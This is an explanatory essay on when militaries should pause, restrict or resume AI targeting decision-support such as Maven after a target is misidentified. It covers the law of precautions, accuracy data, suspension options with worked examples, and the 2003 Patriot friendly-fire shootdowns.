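# Pausing or restricting military AI decision-support after a misidentified target, and who may resume it

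## What AI decision-support does in targeting, and how a target comes to be misidentified

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or ranks information, or recommends a course of action, for a person who then decides. The United States and several other countries now use such software, some of it built on machine learning, to help choose what to attack. Sometimes they misidentify a target, which means they treat a person or object as a lawful target when it is not one. The error can start in old data, a model's output or a person's judgement. When someone discovers it, a commander must decide whether to call off the attack and how much of the software to stop using, and someone must later decide whether to allow its use again. The public evidence is mostly American, and much of it comes from unnamed officials in press reports.

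The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the detection models, which label objects in images, from the platform, which displays those labels alongside much of the staff's other information. News reports often conflate the two. More than 100,000 people had access by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's (2026) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In the same article, another official credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran, or about 340 a day.

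### One building, from database entry to damage assessment

In a fictional example, a long shed with a vehicle yard stands at the edge of a town. In 2015 an analyst enters it in an intelligence database as an army repair workshop. Eleven years later a war begins, and the shed goes through the sequence of steps that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on targeting, though staffs may run several steps at once.

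An officer first nominates the shed, proposing that the command consider it for attack. The staff opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, the legal notes and eventually the exact aimpoints. When the entry meets a minimum standard, the shed joins a list of candidates. Maven can play a part before the nomination. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and its vision models draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a potential target. It also generates candidates by checking open sources against military databases, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. So the shed may come to an officer's attention because somebody consulted the old record, a model flagged lorries in the yard, or the software connected the two.

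The next step is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether the shed is still a workshop and whose it is. Vetting is optional under the 2018 doctrine. Commanders ask for it when the risk of mischaracterisation is high or civilians may share the site, because vetting every target would overwhelm the intelligence agencies. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander.

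Validation is a separate check in which a board or similar body asks whether attacking the shed would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when troops may use force. If so, the shed goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on attacking it. A separate no-strike list names schools, hospitals and other protected places, but it helps the people in the shed only if somebody has added the shed to it. If the board trusts an outdated folder, it can validate the shed as a workshop even though the workshop closed years ago.

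A subordinate command then nominates the shed again, this time for attack within a set period, such as one day's air operations. Specialists match a weapon to it and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. At this stage Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other strike assets, which a user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. Military lawyers advise the commander on the law and the rules of engagement.

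Accounts differ on what language models add to targeting. CSIS lists tools for querying documents and building assistants, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude until the Pentagon turned against the company in 2026. Military Times describes Claude as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes only an interface that links other modules and does not itself recommend targets. If Military Times is right, a faulty language model could rank a building too high and draft the legal justification for striking it. On Joshi's account, the model could mislead an operator, but it would not choose or rank the targets.

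The commander approves the prioritised list, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage through the same feeds. They mainly look at whether the attack had its intended effect, so a strike that destroys a building can be recorded as a success whoever was inside. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

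All this describes planned targets. The same general standards apply to a target that turns up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, but its folder may hold less detail when the commander decides.

Maven mainly speeds up the sequence. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 did that, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but CSIS gives no error rate to support this. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised capacity from about 1,000 targets a day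 to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding.

### Why rules for autonomous weapons may not reach it

With Maven, a person chooses the target and gives the order to strike, even if that takes only a few clicks. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, picks and strikes a target with no further human decision. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes an example from January 2026, when a small drone over a Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

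Rules on autonomous weapons generally cover weapons that act without that decision, so software that leaves the decision to a person can fall outside them. Probasco names Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, as the Pentagon's primary policy on responsible AI, yet she classes Maven as decision-support. The text on lethal autonomous weapons that states agreed in September 2026 has a similar scope and is not binding. The law of armed conflict still governs the attack on the shed, whatever software proposed it. Any gap would be in the rules for the software itself, such as who must test it and when its users must stop using it.

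Some of the people closest to Maven doubt the distinction between decision support and a weapons system. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, relays one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, agreed that Maven was a weapons system. If approval takes a second, the system still meets the definition of decision support because a person is involved, but that person adds little protection against misidentification.

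### Four ways to get the shed wrong

A stale record is a database entry that was once correct, or thought to be correct, but no longer matches the place it describes. For example, if an army leaves a shed in 2019, a furniture maker moves in and nobody updates the entry, every later step in targeting the shed in 2026 may work as designed but rely on a description seven years out of date. According to Military Times, people briefed on early findings told CNN that such a record lay behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

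Even if the database correctly lists the shed as a bus garage, a vision model may label the snow-covered buses there as military trucks. Models tend to make this kind of error when conditions differ from those in their training images. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's satellite-imagery agency, points out in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that targeting needs finer distinctions than ordinary analysis does. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting staff may need to know which model. Labelled images that show such distinctions are scarce, and they become outdated as an enemy modifies or disguises its equipment.

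A display or ranking can mislead even when the underlying data are sound. Suppose the model gave the shed a low score, but the screen shows the same yellow box it shows for a near-certain match. Or suppose the ranking puts the shed third because a workshop would matter a great deal to the enemy, and a tired officer reads third place as a sign of certainty. Confidence scores can also mislead. A general said in 2021 that an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, and he blamed the training data. Pierson finds little doctrine on how to handle such scores. No published investigation appears to have traced a strike to a display or ranking fault, perhaps because such faults are rare or because investigators seldom look for them.

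The last source of misidentification is human error, as when workers carry irrigation pipes across the yard and an analyst watching the drone feed mistakes them for rocket tubes. This can happen without AI. Kraus notes that the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 took place without Maven. A member of the Maven team later argued that AI on the drone's camera feed would have saved the civilians. Nobody can test that claim now, but it points to the serious argument against switching software off by reflex, which is that the people who take over also make mistakes.

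Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, explains why an error from one of these sources survives the human checks meant to catch it. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval of targets could become a formality. Pierson describes the reverse among imagery analysts, who treat automation as merely advisory even where models outperform them. Both could be true, since an analyst who must answer for a written judgement faces different pressures from a targeting cell with a thousand decisions to make.

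### How often Maven's detections are wrong

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and they are now dated. According to Military Times' account of the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the models could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one without its turret. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after vendors retrained the models on new satellite images. In the Philippines, accuracy had fallen to 30% or lower against green backgrounds.

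These numbers are less reliable than they look. The percentage "correct" can combine two kinds of error, missing a tank and mistaking a bus for a tank, and only the second puts a bus garage on a target list. Manson also reports that the team struggled to measure accuracy at all, partly because it lacked a human baseline.

The share of wrong labels that go forward depends heavily on the reviewer, as a rough example shows. Suppose a model produces 1,000 labels, of which 600 are right. A reviewer who judges each label independently, and is correct 84% of the time, passes 504 right labels and 64 wrong ones, so about 11% of the labels passed are wrong. If the reviewer accepts everything, all 400 wrong labels pass and the figure is 40%.

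No newer overall accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps's deputy commander graded the system a "C" in 2024 and that his analysts checked its calls every 90 days against a 2020 baseline, but he gave no scores. The NGA's director told Defense One (2025) that the time taken to detect an object had fallen by 80%, which measures speed rather than accuracy. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy in detecting ships was still below what anyone would want, despite a collection effort that began in 2023. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His analysis concerns early use in Somalia, and a rise in deaths there does not show that the software caused it.

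In a recent test reported by International Business Times UK in *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the startup Vals gave leading general-purpose models satellite photographs of the Minab school and the military compound beside it. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials, more than any other model tested. Vals did not test Maven, whose detectors are separate models.

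### Four kinds of stopping

The source of the error determines which other targets are suspect. If the shed's record was out of date, suspending the vision model won't help, because the same neglected database will produce the next bad target with or without AI. If the model mistook buses for army trucks, other targets based on its labels are suspect, especially those in similar weather and terrain. A display fault affects everyone who uses that screen. If an analyst misread the pipes, that analyst's other judgments need review, along with the instructions and time pressure behind them. At first, though, staff may know only that the shed is full of furniture, and not what caused the error.

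The word "pause" covers four different acts. Cancelling an attack spares only the shed. Suspending a series of attacks also stops other strikes, such as those on all targets identified using records from before 2020, but the software stays in use. Restricting a function keeps the software in use within narrower limits. For example, Maven might still detect ships but not buildings, or a second analyst might have to confirm each label. Suspending the system means that nobody uses Maven until someone approves its return. Staff would then also lose the shared map, including its information on friendly forces and civilian populations.

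Stopping attacks and stopping software take separate orders. A commander can call off the strike on the shed while Maven goes on proposing targets from the same database, or suspend Maven while aircraft work through a list it helped to build. Even with Maven suspended, the shed stays on the list until somebody deletes it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for responsive and verifiable procedures for deleting targets from lists, but they also caution commanders that removing one target may make a whole list ineffective, which gives a staff reason to hesitate.

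## Cancelling the attack: what the law requires once a target is in doubt

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes "apparent" that the target is not military. This would apply if an analyst looked at the shed again while the aircraft were on their way and saw men loading sofas onto a lorry. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack is likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it brings.

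States that never joined the Protocol have almost the same duty under customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as law. Rule 19 in the customary-law study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) requires each party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists the rule as applying in both civil wars and wars between states. The word "feasible" makes the rule slightly less strict than the Protocol. A crew that learns about the furniture once nobody can steer the bomb does not break Rule 19 by failing to stop it.

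### Who has to stop, and how sure they must be

Article 57 places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it doesn't specify who must cancel an attack. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads the duty to cancel as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners did not know. If aircrew sent to bomb a command centre see a protective emblem on it, they must hold off, report what they saw and ask for confirmation. Without confirmation, they may not attack, and the original order is no excuse. By the same reasoning, a Maven operator who notices a playground on the screen must report it.

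NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia shows how the duty applies in practice. On 14 April, its aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to check. They cancelled the operation when reports came back of civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner thinks the planners were right to pause, but adds that they could still be responsible for not doubting the target before the first wave. In another case that April, a pilot noticed a church near the target after releasing his weapon, and steered the weapon into some woods.

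Read alone, the word "apparent" in Article 57(2)(b) seems to require more than suspicion, but the convoy planners stopped on a suspicion because other rules required it. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Quéguiner takes this to mean that anyone in doubt must get more information before attacking, and that someone must update the information if time has passed since the plan was made. Under Articles 50(1) and 52(3), people are presumed civilian in case of doubt, as are objects normally in civilian use, such as houses and schools. Together, these rules require a force to suspend an attack when it has real doubt and to cancel it when it learns that the target is civilian. How much doubt is enough is less settled, and according to the ICRC's casebook, the practical meaning of these duties is often controversial.

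Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking military as well as humanitarian considerations into account. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats a check as feasible, and so compulsory, if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or real targets missed. Quéguiner would have forces use the most effective means reasonably available, though they need not own the world's best reconnaissance equipment. Finding last week's satellite image of the shed may take a few minutes, and the shed cannot move in that time.

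### The American position

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol. Customary law still binds them, though the ICRC's study is one organisation's reading of that law, and governments can dispute it. The United States disputed the presumption of civilian status. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Pentagon asserted that in customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", a passage quoted in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, reports that the new text establishes the presumption and covers feasible precautions to verify targets in more detail. When announcing the change, the U.S. Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act quickly on a good-faith assessment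 of the information they had.

Some military lawyers disliked the change. One of them, writing in Articles of War, objected that doubt almost always exists in targeting and that lawyers could not tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. But Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single fixed threshold of certainty, partly because commanders do not work that way. If they are right, the same amount of doubt might rule out an attack on a shed when the attack can wait, but allow one on a missile launcher about to fire.

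None of this lets an American commander who has seen the sofas continue the attack. The old record was the only evidence that the shed was military, and the commander now knows that the record is wrong. Under the 2023 text, the commander must judge in good faith from the information available now, so the attack has to stop.

### From the attack to the tool

The law is much less clear on whether the commander must also stop using the software that proposed the shed as a target. Article 57 does not mention this. The argument that the law can still require it starts from the duty to verify.

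Wolf contends that this duty applies at every stage where a mistake could put a civilian on the target list, including the choice of method for sorting targets from non-targets. Otherwise careless identification could undo a careful legal assessment. In 1999 NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for another building, and more legal work on the intended target would not have helped. If Wolf is right, the law also governs the decision to use a particular piece of software.

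Whether a force must make a further check can depend on the false-positive rate, which in Wolf's examples is the share of proposed targets that are really civilian. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and two in ten are wrong. A check that halves the errors removes 100 civilians or civilian objects from the list. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the same check removes five. The check takes the same effort in both cases, so a force might be obliged to make it in the first case and might reasonably skip it in the second. Discovering a defect raises the estimated error rate for every proposed target that shares it, so a check that was optional can become compulsory.

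Discovering a misidentified target also changes what the commander knows. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that legality depends partly on whether commanders knew or should have known of the risk. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who told a Sky documentary that internal rules required a review of developed targets every three to five years but that managers accepted much slower work. Before anyone looked at the shed, relying on its outdated entry might have passed for an honest mistake. After that, a strike on another unreviewed entry is harder to excuse, whether or not the commander is criminally liable.

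If no feasible check reduces the errors enough, or if nobody knows how many errors there are, the force cannot verify targets that depend on the software's output and may not attack on that basis. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes the strictest view, that fielding a system without sufficient understanding of its behaviour rules out compliance with the law. Natali Gbele takes a less strict view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), where she argues that commanders must assess the reliability of the system as well as the target. Her position has some older support in a report to the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on the 1999 campaign, which held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. Article 57(1) also requires "constant care" in military operations,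 which Quéguiner takes to be a wider category than attacks. He was not writing about software, but running a target database in wartime seems to fit that category.

The reply is that the law governs attacks and the people who make them. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) itself says that the humans using a system, not the system, must comply with the law. If they verify each target properly, it should not matter which program suggested it. Israel has similarly defended its own systems by pointing to the wider process in which its forces verify targets. Switching the software off is not always safer either, since Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must produce more false positives than people do.

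An army could also restrict a system without halting it. Wolf's main example of a targeting system is Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza to rate residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, though the facts are in dispute. An army could raise the score at which such a system proposes someone as a target. In Wolf's invented figures, accepting only perfect matches makes one proposal in a hundred wrong but misses half the real targets. Alternatively, a person could check the proposal against information that the software did not use. This is more useful than asking whether the result "looks right", because someone reviewing the same data may repeat the software's mistake.

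The reply is right that neither Article 57 nor Rule 19 requires anyone to switch off a program because it produced one bad target. But it depends on an added check that addresses the actual defect and that staff have time to make. Rereading the 2015 entry would not have revealed the furniture. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes. At the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hoped for, it would occupy about 333 analysts at any moment. A commander without them must slow down or stop taking targets from that source, so the duty to verify has much the same effect as a duty to halt. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that high speed will instead become normal and lower everyone's idea of what is feasible. An army could then excuse poor checks by pointing to a pace it had chosen itself, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule.

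### What the Red Cross recommends

The ICRC's submission, dated 11 April 2025, goes beyond the treaty text. Its annex contains 16 recommendations on AI decision-support systems. The last is that users should review their operations afterwards, including how reliable the output was and how people responded to it. Armed forces should also have a process to suspend or discontinue a system when they find problems with its reliability, safety or legal compliance. They should resume using the system only after modifying, re-testing and re-reviewing it. Another recommendation is that developers should re-test whenever such reviews or damage assessments show results below expectations.

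The ICRC calls these proposals preliminary. The annex says that users "must" assess information from all sources reasonably available, but only that a process for suspension "should" be in place. It does not say how serious a problem has to be to justify suspension, who decides, or whether a force may suspend one function and keep the rest. Read literally, the annex would keep a system out of use even where an extra human check dealt with the problem. That is stricter than Article 57, but it removes the temptation to call a hurried check sufficient.

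Some proposals go further than existing law. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for the campaign group Article 36, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. Brian Hudson, in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes a narrower rule for the United States, under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions and start an independent review. He thinks this would reinforce existing law, but he asks Congress to create the rule because civilian deaths do not automatically trigger a suspension now.

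American targeting doctrine does not appear to fill the gap. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 but did not release it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the document warns that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

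### Twenty more targets from the same database

The staff now cancel the strike on the shed and search the target list. Twenty other buildings are listed because of entries last reviewed before 2020. The sofas do not make it apparent that any of the twenty is civilian, and most may still be depots and barracks. But an entry that old can no longer justify an attack by itself, so the staff have to check what other evidence supports attacking each building.

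| Targets | Evidence apart from the old entry | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | New images show a working clinic at one and a primary school at the other | Cancel |
| 11 | None, or none with a date | Suspend at once, even for the 3 with aircraft on the way; attack only if fresh evidence confirms military use |
| 6 | This week's images of army vehicles, and intercepted radio traffic | Proceed once an analyst confirms that this evidence is sound and does not derive from the old entry |
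| 1 | A drone crew is watching a missile launcher there prepare to fire | Proceed after a rapid check of the launcher and its surroundings |

Four analysts, taking 20 minutes per target, could check the eleven unsupported targets in about an hour. That check would be hard to call infeasible for buildings that have stood in the same place for years. The launcher is different because people could die during an hour's delay, and because the crew can see for themselves what they are attacking.

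The old entries may also be wrong about what surrounds a target. If someone has built flats next to one of the six well-supported depots since 2015, the depot is still a lawful target, but the estimate of civilian harm is no longer valid and the staff must redo it before they attack.

A twenty-first target with the same weakness may arrive that afternoon. The commander can order a fresh check on every nomination that rests on an unreviewed entry, or refuse such nominations. Either measure would satisfy the duty to verify with respect to the old records, and already restricts how the staff use the tool.

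## Choosing what to suspend and what to restrict

A commander who refuses nominations based on unreviewed entries has chosen one of about eight measures. The mildest is to delete the shed's record and carry on, and the harshest is to stop using Maven altogether. No published American rule appears to match measures to kinds of error, so whoever has authority to choose must weigh what each measure would stop, what it would miss and what it would disrupt.

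### From one record to the whole system

Deleting the shed's record takes minutes and sacrifices no military advantage, because bombing a furniture workshop has no military value. It prevents another attack on the shed, provided the deletion reaches every copy of the record. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays a CNN report on Minab, describes two target databases, an older one called MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS. An analyst had noticed that the Minab site had changed, but the note was in a separate tool and never reached the database behind the strike list. Maven cannot repair such a record by itself, according to Yeshiva World News' *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If nobody corrects the entry at its source, the shed may reappear as a target, and deleting its record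 does not fix any other outdated entry.

Freezing all targets that share the suspect data deals with those other entries, if the staff can find them. The Pentagon's target-development software already had alerts for intelligence that needed re-verifying, but commanders in a hurry set them aside, according to CNN's sources, as relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. A freeze would turn those alerts into a block that only a fresh check could lift. It would miss any entry whose date somebody had renewed without looking at a new image, and any error that began outside the database. It would mostly delay strikes on fixed sites, because analysts had refreshed mobile and higher-threat targets first. Delay usually matters least for fixed sites, though the people and equipment inside can leave.

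Disabling one model, or going back to its previous version, suits the bus garage better than the shed. If the March version labels snow-covered buses as army lorries, returning to the February version stops new labels of that kind. The old labels remain in the target folders, so the staff also need a log showing which version produced each one. By going back, the staff lose the March version's improvements, including any fixes for earlier faults.

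Raising the confidence threshold removes low-scoring matches, which helps only if higher scores mean a match is more likely to be correct. Going from 70% to 85% would have helped little with the Air Force model that was usually wrong despite its high confidence scores. It would not help in the case of the shed, because a model can correctly identify a long building with a vehicle yard, and do so with high confidence. A higher threshold also misses more real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting already captures less than half of all targets because of camouflage. Camouflaged targets would probably be the first to fall below a higher threshold.

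If the errors seem to cluster, commanders can exclude a type of target or an area before anyone understands the fault. They might bar the model from nominating vehicles in snow or buildings in towns. Errors outside the cluster still get through, and a cluster inferred from two or three cases may not be real. The enemy can also shelter in the excluded category if it learns of the exclusion.

A second source can expose more kinds of error than any of these measures, provided it is independent of the first. Fresh drone footage, for example, might contradict a stale record, a wrong label or a misread display. Suppose each of two sources wrongly confirms one civilian building in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm one in a hundred. If both copied the 2015 entry, both will still wrongly confirm one in ten, and the staff will be more confident than they were with one source.

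Central Command moved partly in this direction after Minab. Yeshiva World News reports dozens of changes to Maven, which now reassesses the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. The command also added more open-source material and tightened its reviews of planned targets. Using more AI for checking does not add a second source when the software rereads the same database. The Minab school's own website would have been one. Getting a second source takes up analysts' time and sensors, since a drone watching the shed cannot watch anything else.

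A cap on approvals per hour is meant to reduce haste and automation bias. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. A cap gives officers time to review each decision, but an officer allowed three approvals an hour can still spend ten seconds on each. It also doesn't help when bad data looks convincing even on a slow reading.

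The burden of a cap is easy to overstate. At the reported wartime pace of about 340 targets a day, checking each target for 20 minutes would take 113 analyst-hours, or about five analysts on duty around the clock. On the first day of the Iran war, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, it would have taken about 14 analysts. These figures exclude the wait for new imagery, which may be the main bottleneck. Analysts had also not managed to update every record before that war began.

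Suspending the whole system stops every error the software contributes, including those from undiscovered faults, so it is the natural choice when the cause is unknown and wrong targets of several unrelated kinds turn up at once. But it doesn't correct the database or the target list that the software has already helped to fill. It also slows work on targets that had nothing wrong with them. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools had cut processes that used to take days to seconds, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*.

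### An invented queue of 1,000 targets

The numbers here are invented. A command has 1,000 targets waiting for attack, and 400 of them are based on records more than five years old. After the discovery at the shed, the staff pick 30 of the 400 at random, recheck their records and find 2 wrong. At that rate, 6.7%, about 27 of the 400 records would be wrong.

Because a sample of 30 is small, the 95% range for the share of old records that are wrong is wide, from 0.8% to 22%, or roughly 3 to 88 records out of 400. If the rate were 0.8%, a sample of 30 would contain two or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 22%, the sample would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Some of the wrong records may describe empty lots, and others may describe a school.

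The table assumes that the staff delete the two bad records in every case, each further check takes 20 minutes, and the checks catch every error.

| Measure | Targets held back at first | Wrong targets among the 400 still open to attack | Further checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 2 bad records only | 2 | About 25 (1 to 86) | None |
| Freeze the old records until checked | 372 | 0 | 123 analyst-hours |
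| Require a fresh source for the whole queue | 972 | 0 | 323 analyst-hours |
| Suspend the software but keep the queue | 2 | About 25 (1 to 86) | None |

Deleting two records and continuing is hard to defend except at the very bottom of the range. If the command attacked 340 targets a day, drawn proportionally from old and new records, it would hit eight or nine wrong targets on the first day, or about 29 at the top of the range. Suspending only the software does no better, because the old records are already in the queue.

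The case for the freeze is less obvious if the true number is 3, since 123 hours of work would then turn up only one more error. At the high end of the range, the analysts would find one about every hour and a half. Either way, the freeze would cause little disruption. Four analysts on duty around the clock would finish in about 31 hours. Meanwhile, the command could attack the 600 targets with newer records and the 28 old ones that passed the recheck. At 340 a day, these would last about 44 hours, so the command would not run out of targets before the analysts finished. If a frozen target is urgent, the staff can check it first.

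A bigger sample would narrow the range without changing the decision. If the staff checked 120 old records and found 8 wrong, the error rate would be the same and the range would be roughly 12 to 51 wrong records. Even finding no errors in a sample of 30 would not justify releasing the rest unchecked, because up to 46 of the 400 records could plausibly still be wrong. A commander can learn from sampling that a group of targets is unsafe much faster than that it is safe.

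Nobody in the example has sampled the 600 newer records. Checking 30 of them would take ten analyst-hours and could show that the freeze is too narrow. If several were wrong, age would not be the main problem, and the commander would have reason to demand a fresh source for the whole queue. If all 30 were right, up to 69 of the 600 could still be wrong, so the sample would support attacking those targets only if each one still went through the usual verification.

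### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American commanders faced a similar choice in 2003 with Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software predates modern AI and classifies whatever the radar tracks according to programmed criteria. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which goes beyond decision support. Still, both shootdowns began with a misclassification that people trusted, which is also how decision support goes wrong.

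The Army had reasons to be careful with Patriot's automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the mode's logic to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where mistaken identity is much more likely. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army trusted it afterwards. Later tests showed the software misclassifying what it tracked, but the warnings never reached crews' training or procedures, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

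During the invasion of Iraq, the system operated among large numbers of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days.

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

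The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, lists several contributory causes. The battery's computer used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, covering types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry wanted much tighter criteria based on what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had no codes loaded for the simpler, unencrypted query that could have served as a backup. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

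The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley says they had under ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's own investigation blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures.

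After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before any shot.

Pilots remained wary of the Patriot batteries. A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 near Najaf, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The pilot disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that no soldiers were hurt.

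On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a false track that Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found one of the F/A-18s instead, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

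The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile, and each report made the operators more confident in the other reports. In this version, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

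The accounts disagree about whether anyone decided to fire, and that affects which restriction would have saved White. If Hawley is right, switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would probably have been enough, because readying a launcher in that mode would not have fired it. If Central Command is right, an officer who trusted the combined reports might have authorised the shot in either mode.

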